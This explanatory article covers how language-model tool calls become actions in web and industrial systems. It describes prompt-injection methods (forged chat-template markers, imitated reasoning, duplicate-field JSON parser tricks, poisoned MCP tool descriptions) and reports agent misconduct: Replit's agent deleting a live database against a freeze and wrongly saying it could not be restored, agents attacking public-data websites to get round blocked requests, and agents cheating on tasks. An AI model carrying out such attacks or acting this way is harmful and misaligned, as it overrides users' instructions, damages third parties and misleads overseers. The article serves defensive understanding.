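# How language model output becomes unintended commands in web systems and industrial control

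## How a model's text becomes an action

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot send an email, delete a record or open a valve by itself, but many applications now put a model inside a larger program that can. The larger program searches the model's output for passages in an agreed format and executes them as shell commands, database queries, web requests or writes to industrial controllers. Errors in the text can then cause errors in a database or a plant, and anyone who can influence the text may be able to influence the action.

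The surrounding program looks for a tool call, which is structured text in which a model names a function and its arguments for a program to run. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The function often passes the arguments to an interpreter, meaning any component that executes the text it receives. Interpreters include shells, which execute operating-system commands; databases, which execute queries; browsers, which execute the scripts in a page; and template engines, which fill in page templates and evaluate expressions inside them.

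### One call, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a chat assistant on its website, and a logged-in customer types "Has order 48213 arrived?" The shop's developer has written a function, `get_order`, that looks up an order in the shop's database. The developer has also written a description of it for the model:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number.",
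  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The last part, the schema, lists the function's arguments and their types. The application combines the developer's standing instructions, the tool description and the customer's question into one input. The model receives even the tool description as text. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* explains that the service inserts function definitions into the system message, which holds the standing instructions, in a syntax that OpenAI trained the models on. The model never receives the function's code, which stays on the shop's server.

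The model then produces tokens. It could answer in prose, but nothing in its input says where the parcel is, so it produces a call instead:

```json
{ "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_id": "48213" } }
```

So far nothing has happened in the database. The application reads the output, recognises the name, takes out the order number and runs the function. The function logs in to the database with the shop's own account, whose password sits in the server's configuration, and sends a query. Here is the record that comes back:

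```json
{
  "order_id": "48213",
  "status": "delivered",
  "courier_note": "Left with neighbour at no. 12"
}
```

The application adds this record to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model can now write that the parcel is with the neighbour at number 12, or it can produce another call, and the application repeats the process. One reply may contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. A single question can therefore trigger a series of actions without anyone typing or reading the calls.

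| Text | Who wrote it | Authority involved |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool description | The shop's developer | The developer decides what the assistant may do |
| Question | The customer | The customer may see their own orders |
| Tool call | The model, on the basis of all the text it received | None of its own |
| Database query | The developer's function, with the model's argument filled in | The shop's database account, which can read every order |
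| Order record | The shop's software and, in the note, the courier | None over the assistant |
| Final answer | The model | None |

The database query can expose another customer's data, because the number 48213 identifies an order without proving that this customer may see it. If the customer types somebody else's order number, a function that doesn't check who owns the order will return that person's delivery details. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. In its example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the refund function takes no parameters and the developer's code supplies the order number. Similarly, the shop knows from the login who the customer is, so it can restrict the query to that person's orders, whatever number the model writes.

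Some tools leave less room for such a check. OpenAI also offers custom tools, which accept any string in place of named arguments, and the guide's example is a tool that runs whatever Python code the model writes. The room for a check also depends on whose computer runs the function. For shell commands and file editing, Anthropic publishes the tool description but the developer's application runs the tool, so the application can inspect a command first. Web searches and page fetches can run on Anthropic's servers instead, and the application usually gets no notice of them until they are complete.

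### Function calling and MCP

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a request needed a function and to answer with matching JSON, the data format in the examples above. In the announcement, a request to email a friend became a call to `send_email`, and a question about last month's orders became a database query. It also warned of a proof-of-concept exploit showing that instructions in untrusted data from a tool could make the model take unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before the application sent an email, posted something online or bought anything.

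Developers still had to write a separate connector for every data source. To address this, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) proposed MCP, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The owner of a database or service sets up an MCP server, which offers tools, and an AI application connects to it as a client. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Postgres and other systems. The client requests the server's list of tools and later calls one by sending its name and arguments. The order lookup above would therefore look almost the same over MCP.

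In the shop example, one developer wrote both the assistant and the tool description. With MCP, however, the description may come from whoever runs the server, and it still becomes part of the model's input. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), instructs clients to distrust the optional notes on a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. It also requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. It strongly recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. The November 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and left that to implementers. Applications that use MCP can therefore differ in whether they ask the user before each purchase.

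Before these connections, the model suggested a list of steps and the user carried them out by hand, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). This was slow, but it gave the user at least some chance to notice a strange step before taking it.

### Requests, cookies and sessions

Many tools act by sending web requests. A web address contains the name of a server and usually a path, such as `/orders/48213`, sometimes followed by a question mark and a list of values. A browser or other program uses the address by sending the server a request, which is a short message containing a method, the path, headers (labelled lines of further information) and sometimes a body.

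Most of what follows involves two request methods, GET and POST. A GET request fetches the page at an address, and any values are included in the address itself. A POST request sends data, such as the contents of a form, in its body for the server to process. Under the HTTP standard, which governs these messages, GET should not be used to request changes on the server, but each site's developers are responsible for following this rule.

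HTTP treats each request separately, so nothing in the protocol itself links a request for an order page to the person who logged in a minute earlier. To make that link, the server typically opens a session after a login, which is a record of who the user is. It then sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that in this case holds an identifier for the session. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it automatically to later requests to that site. Anyone who presents a valid session cookie can act as the logged-in user without the password. The cookie identifies which login a request belongs to, but not who or what caused the browser to send it, which may have been the customer clicking a button or a model operating the browser.

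The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier called a handle, which the model repeats as an ordinary argument in the next call. Unlike a cookie, which a browser copies mechanically, a handle passes through the model's output, where a mistake or manipulation could replace it with another. The Model Context Protocol specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability" and advises servers that know who is calling to check on every call whether that caller may use it. If a server does not identify its callers, possession of the handle is the only proof that a caller may use it, so the handle should be hard to guess and should expire.

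### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The courier's note in the order record came from outside the shop, and the application put it into the same input as the developer's instructions. If the note had contained an instruction to refund the order, and the assistant had a refund tool, the model might have called it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model reads, such as a page, an email or, as here, a record.

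*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early test by Riley Goodside that used no tools. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence included an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a mocking phrase as the translation. The model printed the phrase, which did no harm because the output went to a screen.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that the weakness lies in the technology. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a model works on one stream of tokens and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so defences that mark tokens as one or the other have to impose that distinction. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that complete mitigation may never be possible. That is a judgement about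 the future, and attack success rates vary widely between models and defences. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection.

The term "confused deputy" goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It describes a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Hardy gives an example, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system allowed it to write anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed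 it to overwrite the billing records.

Every line of code was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for each file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the list would have had to be updated for every new sensitive file. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise its use, so that a user could give the compiler only files that the user was entitled to write.

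The shop's lookup function has the same structure. It uses the shop's permission to look up an order number that the customer supplies through the model. A model makes the problem harder to contain. One could list the places where Hardy's compiler wrote a file, but a model's next tool call depends on all the text in its input.

### Improper output handling

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes one for applications built on language models. The fifth entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, defines the problem as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before the application passes it to other components. Prompts can control the output, so OWASP compares passing it on unchecked to giving users indirect access to functions they were not meant to have. In one of its scenarios,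 a chat feature turns requests into database queries, and a user asks for a query that deletes every table. The model does not have to be misled to write the query, and the database executes it unless something checks it first.

OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, the broader concern that people depend too much on the accuracy or suitability of what a model writes. It is overreliance if a customer stays home for nothing because the shop's assistant gave the wrong delivery date. If the assistant's answer contains a script and the customer's browser runs it, the shop has handled output improperly, even if every statement in the answer is true. The 2025 list has no separate entry for overreliance; the closest is the ninth, Misinformation. The distinction is less clear in industrial control, where a model may send a controller a setpoint (the target value for something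 such as temperature) that is correctly formatted but wrong. A check on format alone would let it through, and the factual error would become a physical change.

The recurring fault is that downstream components trust text that outsiders can influence. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight familiar classes of web vulnerability and concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. Five of the classes rest on documented cases, and the other three are scenarios constructed by analogy. The paper tests one of these three scenarios on seven models, which differed substantially in how readily they complied with the attack. The choice of model therefore affects how likely an attack is to succeed, even when the application is at fault.

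*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), pairs prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, and pairs improper output handling with "output-to-execution" vulnerabilities. This is only a classification, but it separates two failures that can occur independently. An attacker can mislead a model that has only harmless tools, and a function that doesn't validate its input can execute a model's text even when nobody has misled the model. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and validating whatever it sends to backend functions. For `get_order`, that means confirming that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. This check works whether the wrong order number came from a typing error, a model's mistake or an attack.

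## Where unintended commands come from

An unintended command may come from text an attacker wrote, an error by the model, or the model's pursuit of a legitimate goal by means nobody authorised. The command can look the same in each case. The shop's assistant might refund the wrong order because a courier's note contained an instruction to do so, because it confused two order numbers, or because a refund was the quickest way to close a complaint. Most published measurements concern attackers.

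### Text from an attacker

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, as Riley Goodside did in the translation test. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues published the first full account of the indirect form, in which an innocent user's request leads the model to the attacker's text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues with formalising the distinction. NIST, the American standards institute, also calls the indirect form agent hijacking.

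The attack is possible because a model receives data and instructions in a single stream of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. A program can send a database a query and a customer's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as part of the query. A model has no such second channel, so developers train it to give more weight to the standing instructions than to tool results. This training produces a tendency, which can be very strong, but attackers look for text that makes the model depart from it.

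The attacks that work best fit this explanation. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful, with a 4.3% success rate, imitated the model's own intermediate reasoning. When they retried successful attacks on other models, the leading strategies included faking the markers that separate parts of the input and faking earlier messages from the user. In each case the attacker's text resembles text that is normally trustworthy, and the model has only the text to go by. Most models in the competition ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so imitated reasoning may work differently on models that reason before answering.

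Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that the success of an injection against an agent (a model that carries out a task over many tool calls) also depends on where the text appears. Injections in tool descriptions and in "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, succeeded more often than injections in the emails and documents the agent was working on. The models apparently gave less weight to outside material, such as those emails and documents, but did not ignore it.

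Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI reported its GPT-6 Sol model's scores in October 2026: 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. If both scores give the share of attacks that failed, nearly 3 in 100 indirect attacks worked, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones.

### What a success rate measures

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, ran the competition with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email directs the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted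 as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and its reply passed the test for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply failed that test in nearly half of those. The higher figure is the relevant one for a command's effects, because an email marked as read stays that way even if the assistant mentions it afterwards.

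The success rate per attempt also doesn't measure how many tasks an attacker can eventually subvert. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected against the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

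These participants could see the conversation their text would enter, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Outside attackers usually have neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside items a day.

### Why persistence changes the figure

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 4.7%, that chance is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures rise more slowly than this because real attempts are not independent. In some scenarios almost every attempt fails, while in others one succeeds quickly.

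Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, show the rise. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for "very strong" attacks on that 2025 model. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, including a test in which the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. TechFeed reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on a newer benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they work widely. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

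| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% | TechFeed |
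| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% | TechFeed |

For Opus 5, fifteen attempts raise the attack success rate tenfold. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort by sending the same email to a thousand companies, without knowing in advance where it will work. If each copy has a 0.2% chance of working, two will work on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

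The type of attack affects the result as much as the number of attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at a rate of 0.5% per attempt in the competition, where participants were still experimenting, and 4.7% in the test with strong attacks. The setting also matters. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards on. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. The two cards do not show that the later model was less resistant to attacks in coding tasks, since the attacks may have become stronger.

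Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers do not choose at random, so that limit may not hold for real attacks. The Opus 5 results are consistent with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

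### Benchmarks and independent tests

Older benchmarks contain fixed sets of attacks. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether tool-using agents follow instructions planted in tool results. InjecAgent runs a similar test and groups attacks by the harm they cause. WASP and OS-Harm cover agents that operate a computer. AgentHarm instead tests whether an agent will help a user who openly asks for something harmful.

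Chen and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for attaching malicious instructions to the end of prewritten tool outputs, in an environment that doesn't change as the agent acts. Fixed attacks also become less useful for testing as models improve. TechFeed notes that the newer benchmark in the table replaced one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. A good result on an old benchmark may therefore show only that the model resists old attacks.

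DTap, the platform that Chen and colleagues built, simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An automated attacker tries different wordings and hiding places. After each attempt, a program checks the simulated service to see whether, for instance, a payment went through, and the attacker uses the result to improve. The team kept the effective attacks, checked them by hand and ran them against several agents. Google's agent framework, ADK, failed in 55.7% of the indirect attacks. Claude Code, the most robust agent, had a failure rate above 25%. These figures are much higher than those in the system cards, partly because the attacks came from a long search and partly because the agents ran on somewhat older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

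The team also found that agents built with Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because the agents issue several tool calls in one batch, which leaves little opportunity to consider each one. A test that graded only the final reply would record some of these runs as safe.

Most of the public figures come from developers' own tests, but the company Gray Swan publishes its tests on new models from late 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's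 Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan works with developers, including Nvidia, but says that it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. With a range this wide, a company's choice of model could determine whether failures are occasional or routine.

### The model's own error

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out a Replit AI agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. According to his online posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it then ran commands that deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases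 from their live ones.

Nobody had attacked Lemkin. The commands were valid, and the agent's database access allowed them. The freeze existed only as a sentence in the model's input, so it worked only if the model followed it. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated, but that explanation was also generated text and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

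One case shows that such errors happen, but not how often. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a more systematic test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published by Baek, Noh and colleagues in June 2026, describes how they gave three agents 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as preparing handover documents for new employees, processing refunds and booking flights. There was no attacker. The agents worked through MCP servers, and the tools returned everything that a real service would, including material irrelevant to the task. Some of the files for new employees, for example, contained sensitive information that didn't belong in a handover.

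None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished the job but read more than they needed or sent information to the wrong people. Baek and colleagues also found that agents' reports sometimes differed from what they had done, much as Replit's agent was wrong about the restoration, so they had a language model judge the whole sequence of tool calls. To check whether a password had leaked, the judge looked at the text the agent had passed to the email tool.

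An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak a password in it. Baek and colleagues marked the safety question as not applicable in such cases and counted them, so that a high safety score would not hide failures to reach the risky step. Their test has only 12 tasks and covers information leaks, so it gives no rate for accidental deletions, but it does show that ordinary requests are enough to produce unsafe tool calls.

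### Legitimate goals, unauthorised means

Sometimes an unauthorised action does serve the user's request. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found examples in the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits web addresses on request and reports what it finds. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access. Most of the agents appeared to be looking up statistics. In May and June 2026, after ordinary requests failed, some of them tried known web attack techniques on three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

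In an earlier case, from March, an agent arrived at such methods gradually while looking for figures on drug enforcement in Thailand. It first requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put a small program into a web address. At each step it was trying to answer the question, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had told it to evade a restriction.

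Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three attacks succeeded, and the agents made only a few attempts at each. But the public records are incomplete, so the researchers could not rule out success by another route. They linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They thought the agents might have learned the behaviour over several rounds of training, but the records do not prove it.

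In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, much of the activity overlapped with cases in the company's "ongoing review of misaligned model activity" and the review would probably take months. OpenAI had contacted the two American organisations and was communicating with the Australian government. The alleged Medicare hack is less clear, since the portal's own code may have directed visitors to an entrance that required no login.

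A week after the first report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed attempts, one on a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and the other on Library and Archives Canada. The researchers had found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information. The harm was therefore limited, but someone who asks for a statistic has not authorised an attack on the website that holds it.

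Gray Swan's tracker roughly measures this tendency by counting how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. iAfrica reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating includes more than breaking into websites, and the low figure for OpenAI's model is weak evidence about the agents in Transluce's records, which were active months earlier. The differences between models suggest that training can reduce the behaviour considerably.

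It is not always clear whether an agent has made an error or used unauthorised means. Replit's agent ignored an explicit prohibition, much like the agents that worked around blocked requests. But deleting the database did nothing for Lemkin's project, while an attack on a statistics site might have produced the statistic. The difference matters to developers because a more capable model should make fewer mistakes but may also find more ways around an obstacle.

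### The limits of filtering for malicious text

A common defence is a filter that scans incoming emails, pages and tool results for hidden instructions. It can stop some attacks, but an attacker with many attempts can keep rewording the text until it passes. The filter does not address the other two origins of unintended commands. In Lemkin's case it would have found only the owner's genuine instructions, and in Transluce's cases probably only a request for data.

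A control on the command itself, like the ownership check on `get_order`, can cover all of them. If Replit's agent had connected through a database account without permission to delete, the database would have rejected the deletion even though the model had ignored the freeze.

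## What is checked before a tool call runs

The program that connects a model to a function such as `get_order` has to decide whether the model's output contains a call, which function the name refers to, what the arguments are, and whether to run the function immediately or ask the user first. These decisions all depend on text, some of which may come from people the developer has never dealt with.

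### From text to function

With many open-weight models, a tool call starts out as ordinary output between two agreed markers. The inference server, which is the program that runs the model, searches for the markers and extracts the text between them. Commercial providers do the equivalent on their own servers. The call to `get_order` may then reach the shop in this form:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
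  "function": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"48213\"}"
  }
}
```

The arguments are a JSON document inside a string, so the application has to parse them separately. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes the steps that follow. A gateway may translate the call from one provider's format into another's. The agent framework parses the call, looks up the function by name and often compares the arguments with the schema. A guard, which can be a person, a set of rules or a filter for confidential data, approves or denies the call and logs the decision. Finally, an executor, such as an MCP server, decodes the arguments again and runs the function.

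Parsing can go wrong without an attacker. If the model's answer quotes a document that contains a complete tool call, a parser that searches plain text for markers may run the quoted call. An interrupted connection can also change a value. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off a call in the middle of the number 12, the lenient parser in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, returned 1. Stricter parsers rejected the incomplete call.

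Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server reports an invalid value, such as a departure date in the past, as a tool error, and the client should pass the error to the model so that it can try again. The model can then correct simple mistakes, but it may also keep changing a value until the check accepts it.

### Schema validation and constrained decoding

The schema for `get_order` requires a string field called `order_id`. A validator compares the finished arguments with the schema and rejects a call that breaks its rules. The developer can tighten the rules, for instance by requiring `order_id` to be exactly five digits.

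Constrained decoding applies the rules while the model is producing the call. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The inference server determines which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the probabilities of the permitted tokens. A permitted token *t* then has probability *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*v*∈*V*</sub> *p*(*v*), where *p* is the model's original probability and *V* is the set of permitted tokens. Under the five-digit rule, only digits can follow the opening quotation mark of the order number.

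This guarantees the form of a completed call, but not its content. Suppose a customer asks "Where is my parcel?" without giving an order number, and the application requires the model to make a call. The model might give digits a combined probability of only 2%, because asking the customer for the number would be a better continuation. Rescaling raises that 2% to 100%, and the shop receives a correctly formatted order number that the customer never gave.

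When a tool call omits an optional field, some components fill in a default value and others do not, so two components could end up with different arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave six commercial models a tool with an optional field, and five left it out in all 40 of their calls. OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains generation to the schema, avoided this problem by always producing complete calls. However, it refused every request whose schema used `oneOf`, a keyword for choosing between alternative sets of rules, so a developer may have to simplify a schema to use strict mode. Strict mode also constrains only what the provider generates, so a gateway can still change the call afterwards.

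### A valid call for the wrong order

Suppose the shop adds a `cancel_order` function. A customer asks to cancel order 48213, but the model swaps two digits and writes 48231, which is another customer's order.

| Check | Result for 48231 |
|---|---|
| The output contains a call in the agreed format | Pass |
| The arguments are valid JSON | Pass |
| The function `cancel_order` exists | Pass |
| `order_id` is a string | Pass |
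| The string has exactly five digits | Pass |
| The order exists in the database | Pass |
| The order belongs to the logged-in customer | Fail |

The schema is the same for every customer, so it cannot express the last rule. The shop could generate a new schema for each login that lists only that customer's order numbers, and constrained decoding would then exclude 48231. The model could still pick the wrong order from that list, and the function would still need its own ownership check in case a call reached it by another route.

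It is easy to write a function that doesn't check whether a record belongs to the user. For example, τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a tool for cancelling airline reservations that checks only whether the reservation exists. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz therefore added a guard to confirm that the reservation belonged to the user before the tool ran, and then showed how an attacker could get past it.

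### One call with two readings

JSON does not specify what a program should do when the same field appears twice. Some parsers keep the first copy and others the last, and some ignore capitalisation in field names. In the airline test, a compromised gateway rewrote a call to include two reservation numbers, under field names that differed only in capitalisation. The guard's parser ignored capitalisation and read the user's own reservation number, so the guard approved the call. The executor accepted only the exact field name, under which the gateway had put another customer's reservation number. The executor cancelled that reservation and refunded $1,203, while the log recorded an approved cancellation of the user's booking.

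Every component behaved as its documentation describes. Such differences in parsing are common. Of 55 pairs of parsers in real use, 43 interpreted at least one repeated or disguised field differently. The attacker must also control something on the path between the model and the guard, which is a demanding but realistic condition. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite a study of 428 third-party routing services that found some already rewriting calls. None of the four agent frameworks examined in that study checked whether a response had changed on the way.

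An attacker who can only plant text in a document has a harder task. None of the ten models tested wrote a repeated or disguised field into the call itself, even when text in a document prompted them to. The exception was tools that take a whole JSON document as a single string argument. When the models were asked to copy a settings file into such a string, they preserved a field with altered capitalisation in 82 of 84 calls. In all 82, a guard written in Python would have approved one action and an executor written in Go would have performed another.

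Schema validation barely helps, because the manipulated calls are valid. Of 7,412 crafted inputs, 361 triggered the attacker's action with no defence and 352 with strict validation. None did when the system parsed each call once, discarded every field outside the approved schema and gave the executor the same parsed result the guard had approved. Where the result crossed a network, the guard also sealed it cryptographically. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz designed both the attacks and this defence, so outside testers may still find gaps.

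### Forged messages and calls

Markers also matter in the model's input, which an application assembles with a chat template. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that the template uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Models trained to favour the developer's instructions over tool results rely on these markers to tell the two apart. If the courier's note in an order record contains the right markers, the model may treat the rest of the note as a message from the shop.

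*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested injections inside forged messages on six models whose templates are public. These succeeded 32.05% of the time on average on AgentDojo, against 5.18% for plain text, and 45.90% on InjecAgent, against 15.13%. An invented conversation in which a fake user gradually persuades a fake assistant succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent. Adding the beginning of a forged tool call also usually raised the success rate. For GLM-4.5 on InjecAgent, the rate was 0% with plain text, 57.3% with forged messages, and 72.2% with the forged call as well. For Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between turns, the rate on the same benchmark rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%.

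The obvious remedy is to stop outside text from producing genuine markers. A model's tokenizer, which converts characters into numbered tokens, normally reserves one number for each marker, but it can encode the same characters as several ordinary tokens, and the text looks identical in every log. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the InjecAgent benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, attacks in which the injected instruction called a harmful tool succeeded 98.2% of the time with reserved tokens and 39.7% with ordinary ones. The success rate fell by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of the four model families.

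Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a drop of only 8 points in the same kind of attack. The drop grew to 50 points when Zhan and colleagues suppressed the model's reasoning, which suggests that it had used this reasoning to detect the forged message from its wording. Deng and colleagues had earlier found almost no effect on this model, but they measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was already so close to 100% that it had little room to change.

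A common software option converts special tokens in outside text into ordinary ones, but only those that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of them, used by 255 of the models, the option misses the markers around tool calls or tool results, where outside text arrives. Even if the option covered every marker, attackers could still use substitute spellings. Attackers who searched for these recovered most of their lost success, reaching a 92.2% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.0% without the defence. The researchers ran the tested models themselves, and commercial services may handle markers differently.

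### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker who writes a tool's description can get instructions to the model without forging anything, because the application routinely includes the description in the model's input. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named this tool poisoning and warned that it could lead to stolen data and unauthorised actions. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to an outside parcel-tracking server. The tool's description could include an instruction to look up the customer's home address first and send it with every tracking request, and the customer would see only the parcel's location.

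Injected instructions need wording that suits where they are placed. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, found that injections written for tool results worked much less well when moved into tool descriptions. The model receives a description before it calls any tool, whereas a tool result arrives in the middle of a task. This is consistent with the finding by Chen and colleagues that descriptions were a better hiding place than emails and documents, since their automated attacker adapted its wording as it went. According to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, success on MCPTox reached 72.8% across tools from 45 live MCP servers when the instructions were written for descriptions.

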